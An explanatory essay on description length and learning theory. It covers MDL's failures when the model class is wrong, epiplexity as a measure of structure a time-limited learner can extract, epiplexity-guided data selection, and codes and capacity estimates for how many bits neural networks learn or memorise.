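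Mixture codes and Shtarkov's code are an exception. Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields showed in 2000 that these codes can fail to recognise a fair coin if the order of the Markov chain is unlimited. The table for string A suggests why. A chain of such high order that no history repeats predicts one half every time, which is correct for a fair coin, so it uses exactly n bits for n flips. The order-0 code uses about ½ log₂ n bits more, because it has to estimate the coin's bias from the flips. Once there are more than a few million flips, stating the high order takes fewer bits than that, so the high order gives the shorter description and is chosen over the correct order, 0.

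### When every model is wrong

MDL was supposed not to depend on a true model, but its most serious failure occurs when the source lies outside the model class. Peter Grünwald and John Langford found that both MDL and Bayesian inference can then keep selecting a bad model no matter how much data arrives. They constructed infinite lists of models in which one model is closest to the source in relative entropy and predicts best by several measures, yet the learner doesn't settle on it.

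Their examples were artificial, but *Minimum Description Length Revisited* reports that in 2017 Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen produced the failure in ordinary linear regression, and that Rianne de Heide found it in some real data sets. With a finite number of classes, the learner eventually selects the best one, but it may select very bad ones even with fairly large samples.

The proofs of consistency fail because the no-hypercompression inequality limits how often another model can compress the data better than the true source, but not how often one can compress it better than the best model in the class. Suppose a class contains two models of a coin, with 20 and 80 percent heads, and the actual coin lands on heads 49 percent of the time. The 20 percent model is slightly better. Each head takes 2 fewer bits to encode with the 80 percent model, and each tail takes 2 more. In 1,000 flips, the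 worse model gives a code at least 20 bits shorter about one time in six. If the better model were true, the inequality would limit the chance of this to one in a million.

With only two models, minimum description length eventually selects the better one, but with an infinite list, it can keep selecting new bad models instead as the data grow.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the learner trust the data less. It raises every probability Q_θ(x) to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. In a two-part code, this means choosing the model that minimises

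bits to name the model + η × code length of the data under the model.

If η is small enough, a version of the inequality holds for the best model in the class. For the two coins, η has to be about 0.029, which reduces a lead of 20 bits to about 0.6 bits. If the 20 percent coin were the true source, this caution would be unnecessary, and the learner would need about 35 times as many flips to become equally confident.

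Neither standard MDL nor standard Bayesian inference can learn η from the data, so Grünwald developed the Safe Bayesian algorithm to do it. The algorithm was designed for Bayesian mixtures, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* says only that the same change should work for MDL in general. The change also weakens the link with compression, because when η is below 1, the adjusted probabilities add up to more than 1 and so, by Kraft's inequality, don't correspond to any code. A learner that uses them may pick a better model, but it no longer picks the one that gives the shortest description of the data.

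## Regularity for a learner with limited computation

Encryption software uses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks like coin flips. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator and the seed make a short program for the output, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits, and its randomness deficiency relative to a fair coin is more than 990,000 bits. A learner could in principle save nearly all of the million bits, but a learner who doesn't know the seed has no practical way to find the short program, because there are about 10^77 seeds to try.

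The random number generator RANDU also has a short program, and a simple test showed that its output was not random. Cryptographers demand more of a generator. They call a test feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. They call a generator pseudorandom if, for every feasible test, the probability that the test accepts the generator's output differs from the probability that it accepts coin flips by at most a negligible amount ε. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to requiring that no feasible method predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers assume, without proof, that such generators exist. They do exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of modern cryptography depends on such functions.

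### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on running time, so it can't express the fact that these million bits are noise to any real learner. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues added a time limit to the two-part code. In their version, a model Q is a program that can calculate the probability of any data of n bits, and can also draw random samples, within T(n) steps. If |Q| is the length of the program in bits, the best model is the one that minimises

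|Q| + average of −log₂ Q(X),

where the average runs over data X from the source. For this model, the first term is the epiplexity S_T (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second is the time-bounded entropy H_T.

Like Kolmogorov's structural information, epiplexity is close to zero both for n fair coin flips and for a string of n bits that alternates between 0 and 1. The time-bounded entropy is about n bits for the coin flips and close to zero for the alternating string. A source has high epiplexity only if a long model shortens the average description of the data by at least one bit for each bit added to the model.

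The definition contains no reference distribution. If we add one, such as the fair coin, the largest expected saving within the time limit is n − (S_T + H_T). *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) adapts the idea to markets and counts only the compression beyond a stated benchmark.

For a pseudorandom generator with output of n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial time limit,

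n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. The proof turns a good code into a test. Given a feasible code, checking whether a string's codeword has at most n − t bits is a feasible test. By the no-hypercompression inequality, coin flips pass it with probability at most 2^(−t), so the generator's output passes with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε. Adding up these limits for t = 1 to n shows that the code saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average. Since the fair coin's code is always available, S_T + H_T can't exceed n by more than a constant, which leaves almost nothing for the model.

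The million bits from a 256-bit seed therefore have a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits but a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million. The theorem depends on averaging over random seeds. If the seed were always the same, a program could contain the seed and print the output quickly. That program would count under the definition no matter how long it took to find, because the definition limits only how long the model runs.

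Adding a time limit to Koppel's sophistication would not have been enough, because an interpreter with a timer halts on every input and so could serve as the model for every string. Epiplexity avoids this problem because its models must calculate probabilities, and an interpreter could calculate a string's probability only by running an enormous number of programs.

### Information created by computation

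In Shannon's theory, applying a fixed function to data never increases their entropy. Likewise, the Kolmogorov complexity of f(x) exceeds that of x by at most the length of a program for f, up to a constant. But a pseudorandom generator raises time-bounded entropy from about 256 bits to about a million. The increase is limited when a short, fast program can undo the function, because a learner can undo it too and describe the original data instead. Finzi and colleagues conclude that people creating informative synthetic data should use functions without a simple, fast inverse.

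A generator creates only noise, so they also looked for computations that create structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules and eight bits specify any one of them.

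Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. For each rule, they tried networks of many sizes and looked for the shortest two-part code for 100 million tokens of output. (Tokens are the symbols a network reads and writes.) They estimated each model's length from its training run. A network's loss is its average code length per token, and the simplest estimate of the model's length is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss.

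| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then stops | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Doesn't fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex patterns | Keeps falling | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the pattern has moved 48 cells to the right. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can keep learning more about them. The same short program produces all three kinds of data when given different eight-bit numbers, so program length can't explain the difference.

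Chaotic systems can create noise and structure together. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, amplify any small error exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state of the system so far ahead that an error would grow by a factor of about 10^13. Given the starting state to ten bits of precision, the model did no better than one that never saw it. But the model did learn roughly how often the system visits each region. This distribution is shaped like a butterfly and is hard to guess from the equations.

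### The order of the data

Shannon entropy also doesn't depend on the order of the data. Describing X and then Y takes as many bits on average as describing Y and then X, and the same holds for Kolmogorov complexity up to small terms. But a learner with limited time may find one order much easier. If a message lists two large primes and then their product, the product takes almost no extra bits, but if the product comes first, the learner has to factor it to predict the primes.

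Finzi and colleagues prove a general version for one-way functions that rearrange the n-bit strings. Let X be a random string and Y = f(X). Describing Y given X takes only a constant number of bits, but describing X given Y takes more than c log₂ n bits for any constant c, once n is large enough. A model that describes X given Y in L bits on average can also guess X from Y with a success rate of at least 2^(−L). If L were only a constant multiple of log n, the guesses would succeed too often for f to be one-way.

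Rule 30 seems hard to reverse, and Finzi and colleagues used it to look for this gap. With eight steps of the rule instead of 48, a network learned to predict the later row from the earlier one perfectly, but networks that predicted the earlier row from the later one did not reach the lowest possible loss. The success with eight steps also shows that whether rule 30's output is noise depends on the number of steps and the learner's compute budget.

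Their chess experiment tests whether the order of the data also affects structure. They took games from the website Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, with the final board either after or before the moves. Working out the final board from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while working out the moves from the final board requires guessing how the game went. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on about 5 billion tokens. With little computation, the order made no difference. With more, the board-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning the networks predicted it less well but learned more from it.

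Finzi and colleagues then trained a 10-million-parameter network of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did about equally well on hard chess puzzles, which require finding the best moves. The board-first network was significantly more accurate at sorting positions into nine classes, from clearly lost to clearly won, as judged by the chess program Stockfish.

This result fits the idea that higher epiplexity means more reusable knowledge, but the format of the tasks could also explain it. In the evaluation task, the network is given a board and must produce what comes next, as the board-first network did in training. The moves-first network had produced boards in training but had never continued from one. However, the puzzles are given as sequences of moves, which should favour the moves-first network, and it had no advantage on them. An evaluation task that presents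 positions as moves would help to separate the two explanations.

### Models longer than the program behind the data

With unlimited computation, a learner should never need a longer program than the one that produced the data, because that program is already a perfect model of the source. Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with limited computation may need a longer one, because predicting data is a different task from producing them. They quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that names the criminal near the end. A reader has to solve the case to predict the name, but the author may simply have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards.

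With unlimited time, a learner could try every choice the author might have made and keep those that fit the text. The program for this search is hardly longer than the author's own program. A learner with limited time needs shortcuts, and describing them makes the model longer.

In one experiment, the data came from random Markov chains with eight symbols. Each example listed the chain's transition probabilities, except those for h of the symbols, and then gave 512 symbols from the chain. The network only had to look up the probabilities when h was 0, and had to estimate all of them by counting earlier transitions when h was 8. For values in between, it needed both methods, and the estimated epiplexity was highest. The program that produced the data has the full table, so it never estimates any probabilities.

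In another experiment, networks had to predict the row of a rule 30 automaton after four steps, with up to five of the 32 starting cells hidden. The networks eventually reached the lowest possible loss, one bit per hidden cell, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is what one would expect if they were in effect trying every combination of hidden values. Their epiplexity also grew with the number of hidden cells.

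Finzi and colleagues think it likely, but haven't proved, that a limited learner's best model can be larger than the program that generated the data by any amount, even if the learner has more time than the generator. Chess is an informal example. Its rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every continuation, but the search would take far too long. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters.

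If shortcuts make the model longer, a learner with enough computing to do without them should switch back to a short model. Finzi and colleagues found this with rule 54. They trained some networks to predict the row after 64 steps directly and others to write out every fourth row along the way. At first, more computing helped the direct networks find shorter total descriptions, and their epiplexity rose, presumably because they learned more about the travelling patterns and their collisions. Past a certain computing budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave a much shorter description, and epiplexity fell sharply. These networks had probably learned the rule itself and could apply it repeatedly.

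The fall shows that epiplexity can decrease as the budget grows; the total S_T + H_T never increases. It doesn't show that a learner would discover the short rule unaided, because the researchers supplied the intermediate rows. Networks that wrote out only one, three or seven of those rows did no better than the direct ones. For natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic budget. A simulation of physics from its basic laws might be a shorter model of the world's text and images, but nobody could run it.

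### Estimates for text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters. Their main text and appendix give 5 billion tokens per source, but the chart's caption gives 1 billion. The larger figure fits the budget better. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and evaluation takes about 2. Training the largest network on 5 billion tokens and evaluating it on another 5 billion therefore takes about 6.4 × 10^18 operations.

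Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99 percent of it was random, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels. In every case, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the difference in epiplexity helps explain why training on text gives a model abilities in many other areas, while training on images doesn't.

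To estimate epiplexity for larger data sets, they used published scaling laws, formulas for how a network's loss falls as its size and training data grow. Suppose that, for a very large network, the loss after D tokens exceeds its eventual minimum by (D₀/D)^β. With unlimited computing, the estimated epiplexity of a data set of N tokens is then

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × N^(1−β),

multiplied by 1.44 to convert it to bits. For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits for text and 5 billion for 32-by-32-pixel images. For images that another network has first converted into a 32-by-32 grid of codes, they give about 14 billion. The ranking of text and images is the same as in the smaller experiment, but the amount of structure in images depends heavily on how the images are written down.

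### How firm the measure is

Finzi and colleagues have proved a result far weaker than these estimates. If one-way functions exist, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, and log₂ n is only about 43 for a terabyte of data. The proof uses sources that each depend on a secret key. A short model that worked for many keys would break the encryption, and there are too few short models to cover all the keys one by one. So for some key, which the proof doesn't identify, the best model has to be longer.

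The estimates also depend on the learner. In the scaling formula, a small β means the loss falls slowly, which gives a high epiplexity for large data sets. But a badly designed network also learns slowly, so its loss curve could suggest structure that isn't in the data. The definition reduces this risk by requiring the network with the shortest total description, though in practice this is only the best of the networks somebody has tried. Finzi and colleagues varied the size, shape and training length of their networks, but always used transformers. They expect the resulting errors to be too small to reverse a large difference between data sets. This is plausible when comparing text with pixels, but less certain when the estimates are close.

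Repeated blocks are a problem for epiplexity, as they were for Kolmogorov's structural information. If the data always consist of the same repeated block, a model that contains the block and one that learns it from the first copy give nearly the same total, so a small difference in program length determines whether the block counts towards the epiplexity.

If the model does contain the block, those bits are useless for any other data. Finzi and colleagues accept that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because epiplexity measures how much structure a model has to contain, whatever that structure is about.

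### Choosing and generating training data

The hope is that data with high epiplexity will still be more useful on average, because a model that has learned more has more to reuse. An early sign came from ADO, a method by Yiding Jiang and colleagues that gives a language model more of the kinds of text on which its loss is falling fastest. Finzi and colleagues found that ADO selected text with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did, although it wasn't designed to, and the resulting model did better on other tasks.

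Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the connection directly by training a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text for training language models. Models trained on parts with higher estimated epiplexity tended to score higher on seven unrelated tasks, with a correlation of 0.88. The researchers acknowledge that five data points are suggestive but not conclusive.

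Their selection method, EpiSelect, repeatedly fits a scaling law to the model's loss on each kind of text and predicts how much epiplexity another token of that kind would add. If each kind of text affected only its own loss, the predicted gain would be

α × (current loss − predicted minimum),

where α measures how steeply the loss falls. EpiSelect then samples more from the kinds with larger gains, so it avoids text that the model has already mastered and text that it can't learn to predict. The full version also estimates how much each kind of text helps with the others.

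Su and colleagues found that the Pile itself was a poor test of selection methods, because a model trained only on its largest part, ordinary web text, did better than one trained with ADO. They switched to a more balanced collection, the Common Pile, with 30 kinds of text. This table shows the average accuracy in percent on ten tasks after training on about 15 billion tokens:

| Method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
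|---|---|---|
| Sampling by size | 38.7 | 42.2 |
| ADO | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 | 43.3 |

Each figure is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5 points. EpiSelect is indistinguishable from ADO for the smaller model and half a point better for the larger one. This gain is modest, and both models are far smaller than those in commercial use. Su and colleagues also have no proof that maximising their estimate maximises epiplexity.

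They also tried to generate text with high epiplexity. In EpiGen, one copy of the language model GPT-2 generates text and another learns from it. The generator is rewarded when training on the new text lowers the learner's loss on a sample of everything generated so far. A generator rewarded instead for producing probable text became repetitive, with 47 percent of its four-token sequences repeated, compared with under 1 percent for EpiGen. A generator rewarded only for the learner's progress on the newest text drifted towards noise.

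EpiGen's reward therefore favours neither trivial text nor noise, but the evidence that it improves the learner is weak. With EpiGen, the learner's average score on a standard set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Training on text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't come from maximising epiplexity. The learner also became slightly worse at predicting real text.

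In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use epiplexity to explain why language models that invent their own exercises often stop improving. In one such system, the model began posing trivial problems whose answer was the input. Liu and colleagues argue that each round has to contain more learnable structure than the last, which eventually requires a larger model or outside information.

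Estimating epiplexity from a whole training run is too slow if a network has to maximise it at every step. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) examines a faster approximation by Zhang and Levin. A linear formula takes a fixed random network's output for an image and predicts the representation that a second, trainable network gives the same image. The score depends only on the strength of the formula in each independent direction. For a fixed total strength, the score is highest when the strength is spread evenly, so it rewards representations that vary in many directions.

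Vivekananda and colleagues construct two representations with identical scores, one that allows perfect classification and one that allows only guessing. The score measures the amount of variation, not whether the variation is related to the classes. This is an objection to the approximation, but it also applies to epiplexity, which measures the amount of structure regardless of what the structure is about.

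They also trained image networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, without using the labels. When the fixed network received partly hidden versions of each image instead of the whole image, accuracy in a later classification test rose from 3.2 to 7.0 percent. These figures are low because training was short, but the improvement appeared in both runs. The researchers' alternative score produced representations that were much easier to predict, with 84 percent of the prediction error removed, compared with 19 percent for the most accurate network. However, classification accuracy with the alternative score was only 3.3 percent.

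## How many bits a neural network learns

A neural network with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits. Before training, the parameters are the output of a pseudorandom generator, so a short program and a seed describe all of them. Training on a single sentence changes nearly every parameter, but anyone with the program, the seed and the sentence can repeat the training. The description of the network has therefore grown by at most the length of the sentence.

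Compressing the parameters directly would miss this. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out that the parameters of such a network are typically neither mostly zero nor built up from a few simple patterns, and that rounding them too coarsely changes the network's output.

Counting only the parameters that training changes doesn't work much better. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits.

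The numerical accuracy of a compressed copy is also a poor guide to how much of the model's learning it preserves. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that researchers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They compared two codes that each used about one bit per parameter. The code with the slightly smaller numerical error kept only 3 percent of what the model had gained from training on maths problems, while the other kept 86 percent. The first code had removed parameters that mattered for the model's behaviour, even though removing them added little numerical error.

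### Coding the training data instead

In 2018, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier compared several codes for the labels of standard image datasets, given the images. Choosing among ten classes takes 3.32 bits, so the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits take about 199,000 bits to write out directly. A two-part code that starts with a million parameters at 32 bits each uses 32 million bits before the first label.

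A variational code describes each parameter with a bell curve instead of an exact value. Training makes the curve wide if the parameter's exact value hardly matters and narrow if it does. Encoding the parameters takes as many bits as the relative entropy between these curves and a distribution fixed in advance, so a parameter that can be left imprecise takes almost no bits. Blier and Ollivier found that these codes were still far longer than prequential codes, in which the receiver trains an identical network on the labels decoded so far and never needs to be sent the parameters.

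Part of the trouble with variational codes may be that short ones are hard to find. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a variational code that favours a simple solution to an algorithmic task, one that also works well on new data. But standard training from random parameters failed to find that solution.

A prequential code describes the labels and the network together, so its total length doesn't show how many bits describe the network. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Blier and Ollivier argued that the total includes the network's description but didn't say how long that description is. To get the regret, Yang and colleagues subtract from the total the number of bits that the final network needs to encode the same labels. They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost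 perfectly, the average regret is at least the description length of the parameters in a code based on the networks that the training method tends to produce.

The regret doesn't distinguish useful knowledge from memorised noise. If the labels of the 60,000 digits were random, each would take about 3.32 bits to encode when it first appeared. A network that later memorised them all would need almost no bits to encode them, so the regret would be about 199,000 bits, even though the network had learned nothing about digits.

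Another problem is whether to count a pretrained model as part of the compressed size. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, as a compressor. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it compressed images better than the PNG format and speech better than FLAC, a standard format for lossless audio. But the model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and each data set was only about one gigabyte. A compressor of that size that halves the data saves space overall only if there are more than 280 gigabytes to compress.

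The 140 gigabytes of Chinchilla's weights count only if the receiver doesn't already have the model. Measuring the total structure that Chinchilla's predictions capture requires counting the model's description, which takes at most 140 gigabytes. To measure what a pretrained model learns from further training, the sender and receiver can both start with the pretrained model, so its size isn't counted.

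### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for this second case. The model starts from its pretrained parameters and encodes each label before training on it. Let L be the average number of bits that the final model needs for the label of a new example. The excess description length is then

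Σ (code length of label i when it first appears − L),

where the sum runs over the training examples. Further passes through the data affect only L.

Suppose a pretrained model needs 3 bits per label and, after training on 1,000 examples, needs 1 bit for each new label. The excess is the number of extra bits the model needed while it was still learning, compared with what the final model needs for the same number of new labels. If the whole improvement comes right after the tenth example, the first pass takes 1,020 bits and the excess is 20. If the improvement is spread evenly over all the examples, the first pass takes about 2,000 bits and the excess is about 1,000. In both cases, the final model saves 2,000 bits on the next 1,000 labels relative to the pretrained model.

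An older measure, the surplus description length that William Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead subtracts the lowest average code length that any model in the class could reach. This minimum is unknown for most real data, whereas measuring L requires only a test set. The final model can't beat the best one on average, so the excess is at most the surplus, and the two are equal when training finds the best model.

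Both measures depend on the training method. If two methods end with equally good models, the slower one has the higher excess, because it encodes more labels with a poor model. Donoway and colleagues ask whether some method could maximise the excess and so learn as efficiently as possible, but among methods with the same final performance, the one with the highest excess is the slowest.

With random labels, the excess is about zero if the model keeps giving every possible label equal probability on new examples. With four possible labels, each training label takes 2 bits when it first appears, and each new label after training also takes 2 bits. Over 1,000 examples, the excess is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 bits. If memorising the training labels makes the model overconfident, it may need 3 bits for each new label, which makes the excess −1,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the average excess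 can't be negative as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data.

A single example can settle which of m possible rules is correct. If the model gives all the rules equal weight and only one of them predicts the observed label, that label has probability 1/m and takes log₂ m bits to encode. The model then puts all its weight on that rule and needs no bits to encode new labels, so the excess is log₂ m bits. With 1,024 rules, the excess is 10 bits, even if the label is only a yes or a no.

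Such an example must be surprising, because the other 1,023 rules all predicted the opposite label. On average, a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so Donoway and colleagues are wrong to write that a label with little entropy can have as much as log₂ m bits of mutual information with the rule. The formal version of their claim also assumes that the same number of rules predict each label, which is possible here only if there are as many labels as rules.

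Even one bit can be very useful, though. Suppose a pretrained model can already tell good reviews from bad ones but doesn't know which kind to label A. The first label takes one bit to encode and settles this. If the model didn't learn from it, each of the next 1,000 labels would take a bit too, so an excess of 1 bit saves 1,000 bits on those labels.

### Elicited and taught abilities

Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has, as in the review example, from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The difference matters for safety because a dangerous ability that takes only a few examples to bring out is a greater risk than one that takes a lot of training. Accuracy before fine-tuning isn't enough to distinguish the two, since a model may fail at a task in either case.

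An elicited ability should have a small total excess, and the excess per example should fall from the start. For a taught ability, the excess per example may rise first. Suppose a task depends on 100 unrelated facts, and each example uses one of them at random. A label takes 5 bits if the model hasn't seen the fact before and none if it has. The averages in bits are as follows:

| Training examples | First pass | As many new labels | Excess | Excess per example |
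|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 180 | 418 | 147 | 271 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.5 |

After ten examples, the model has stored about 48 bits of facts but lacks about 90 of the 100 facts, so it does nearly as badly on new labels as it did in training. The excess per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact and then falls, because most further examples repeat facts the model already knows.

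The format of the responses can also change the shape of the curve. If they have to begin with a set phrase, the model learns the phrase from the first few examples, which adds an early burst of excess even when the ability being taught takes much longer to learn. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits of the answer itself.

They also summarise experiments with several families of language models on arithmetic and reasoning. In the most informative one, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, so they knew it was present, and then fine-tuned the model on a related task. The amount of information at which the task became learnable fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the taught shape to the elicited one. Randomly permuting the labels reduced the excess to almost zero, as expected.

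*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same two patterns for reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. A few bits in a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

The measure also helps predict when an adapter will do worse than training the whole model. Donoway and colleagues report that this happens above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 excess bits per trainable parameter for elicited abilities, and above about 1 for taught ones. The threshold should be the same in both cases if it depended only on storage space, and Donoway and colleagues have no theory for why it differs.

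### Requential coding

Subtracting bits from a prequential code estimates how much a network has learned, but it doesn't give a shorter code from which anyone could rebuild the network. Finzi and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to estimate epiplexity from the area above the final loss. Qiu and colleagues wanted an actual code for the network that doesn't also have to reproduce the training data.

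The method uses two networks, a student and a teacher that trains on real data. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate texts. The encoder picks one by a rule that makes the chosen text statistically equivalent to one written by the teacher, and sends only its number. The student then trains on the chosen text. A receiver with the same starting student and random seed can use the numbers to regenerate the chosen texts and repeat the training. This rebuilds the student exactly, without the teacher or the real data.

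Suppose the student gives 16 sentences equal probability. If the teacher would write only one of them, the encoder has to look through about 16 candidates, and the number identifying the one it picks takes about 4 bits. If the teacher also gives all 16 equal probability, the encoder can pick the first candidate, and the number takes almost no bits. A prequential code uses 4 bits in both cases, because it has to reproduce the particular sentence in the data.

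In general, a step takes about D(teacher‖student) bits, the relative entropy between the two networks' distributions. The student's current predictions are the baseline. If D is this relative entropy, Qiu and colleagues prove that the average message has at most

D + 2 log₂ (1 + D) + 5.21

bits. The last two terms hardly matter when one message covers a batch of half a million tokens. The total depends on neither the number of parameters nor the randomness of the data, but it does depend on the teacher, which should stay only slightly ahead of the student. Qiu and colleagues therefore average out the noise in the teacher's parameters. From time to time they also reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until it is as good as before, which usually leaves it closer to the student.

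Sending a large network this way is impractical because the encoder would have to examine about 2^D candidates at each step. For a step that takes 1,000 bits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But drawing texts directly from the teacher and adding up the relative entropies gives the length of the code without producing the code itself. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

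Qiu and colleagues compared codes for networks with about 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens of web text, text split into characters, or small images. Storing the parameters takes 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits each and 400 million at 4 bits each, which is about the lowest precision the best rounding methods can reach with little loss of performance. The prequential code was longer than 3.2 billion bits, so it did not compress the network. The requential code was shorter than 400 million bits for all three kinds of data, though not by much for web text. It was also well below the estimate from subtracting the final loss.

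### Larger networks and different data

Surprisingly, larger networks need fewer bits to reach the same performance. Qiu and colleagues took the final loss of the smallest network as the target and measured how many bits each larger network needed to reach it. The number of bits fell as the parameter count grew about a hundredfold. The same happened when they averaged the predictions of up to eight networks that all learned from one stream of messages.

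Larger networks learn more from each example, so they need fewer messages from the teacher. A code that states the parameters can't benefit from this, because its length grows with the size of the network. But the receiver has to train the larger network, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation explains part of the advantage. They think smaller networks might also have shorter codes if a larger network helped encode their training data. The result shows that having more parameters doesn't require a longer description, but not that larger networks learn simpler functions.

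They also trained networks on different kinds of data, using 5 billion tokens of each. Random strings and endlessly repeating strings gave very short requential codes, images gave much longer ones, and text gave the longest. On random strings, teacher and student both learn to give every symbol the same probability, so the teacher's choices take almost no bits to encode. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because most of its bits encoded the unpredictable part of the data. The ranking of text above images agrees with the earlier estimates of epiplexity.

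The length of a requential code is still only an upper limit on how much a network has learned. The length never goes down during training, so it includes things the student learned and later forgot. The code also describes the student, which isn't exactly the same as a network trained on the real data.

### Memorisation relative to a reference model

None of these measures says whether a network has stored a particular sentence. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorisation by comparing the network with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the kind of data in question. If P is the reference model and Q the trained network, the unintended memorisation of a text x is

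K(x | P) − K(x | P, Q),

the number of bits by which having the trained network shortens the description of x for someone who already has the reference model. Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, Morris and colleagues use the two models' code lengths and take the shorter one when both models are available. The estimate is then

max(0, log₂ (Q(x)/P(x))),

which is the saving on x, except that it can't fall below zero.

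If a sentence with an invented phone number takes 70 bits to encode under the reference model and 30 under the trained network, the network has memorised 40 bits of it. A correct sum takes few bits under any model that can add, so it counts as almost no memorisation even if it was in the training data. The rest of the network's information about the data counts as generalisation.

How much counts as memorised depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues use a model trained on much more data. With a weaker reference, ordinary grammar would start to count as memorised. If the reference had itself memorised a sentence, the measurement would miss that the model being tested had memorised it too.

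Random strings avoid this difficulty because the right reference is the uniform distribution, so everything a network saves on them is memorisation. A token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits to encode, but almost none using a network that has memorised it. Morris and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger sets of random strings until the total saving stopped growing. The limit was 3.51 bits per parameter for parameters stored at 16 bits and 3.83 at 32 bits, so doubling the storage added only 9 percent. The 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives an overall figure of about 3.6. At that rate, a network with a billion parameters can memorise about 450 megabytes.

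On real text, networks memorised more as the amount of data grew, until they reached this capacity. With still more data, unintended memorisation fell as the networks began to generalise.

Other experiments give different capacities. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with parameters rounded to 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and small transformers, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 therefore depends on the network, the data and the training method. It is also a lower limit on what the parameters could hold, since a better training method might store more.

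A network's capacity is how much it can learn, not an estimate of how much it has learned from ordinary data. Qiu and colleagues found requential codes of around 1 bit per parameter for language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computation.

### One fine-tuning run

Suppose a pretrained model answers multiple-choice questions with four options. Before it learns the format, encoding each correct answer with its predictions takes 2 bits. After ten examples, it takes 0.2 bits. Training continues through 1,000 questions and then repeats them until the model has memorized every training answer, but each answer to a new question still takes 0.2 bits.

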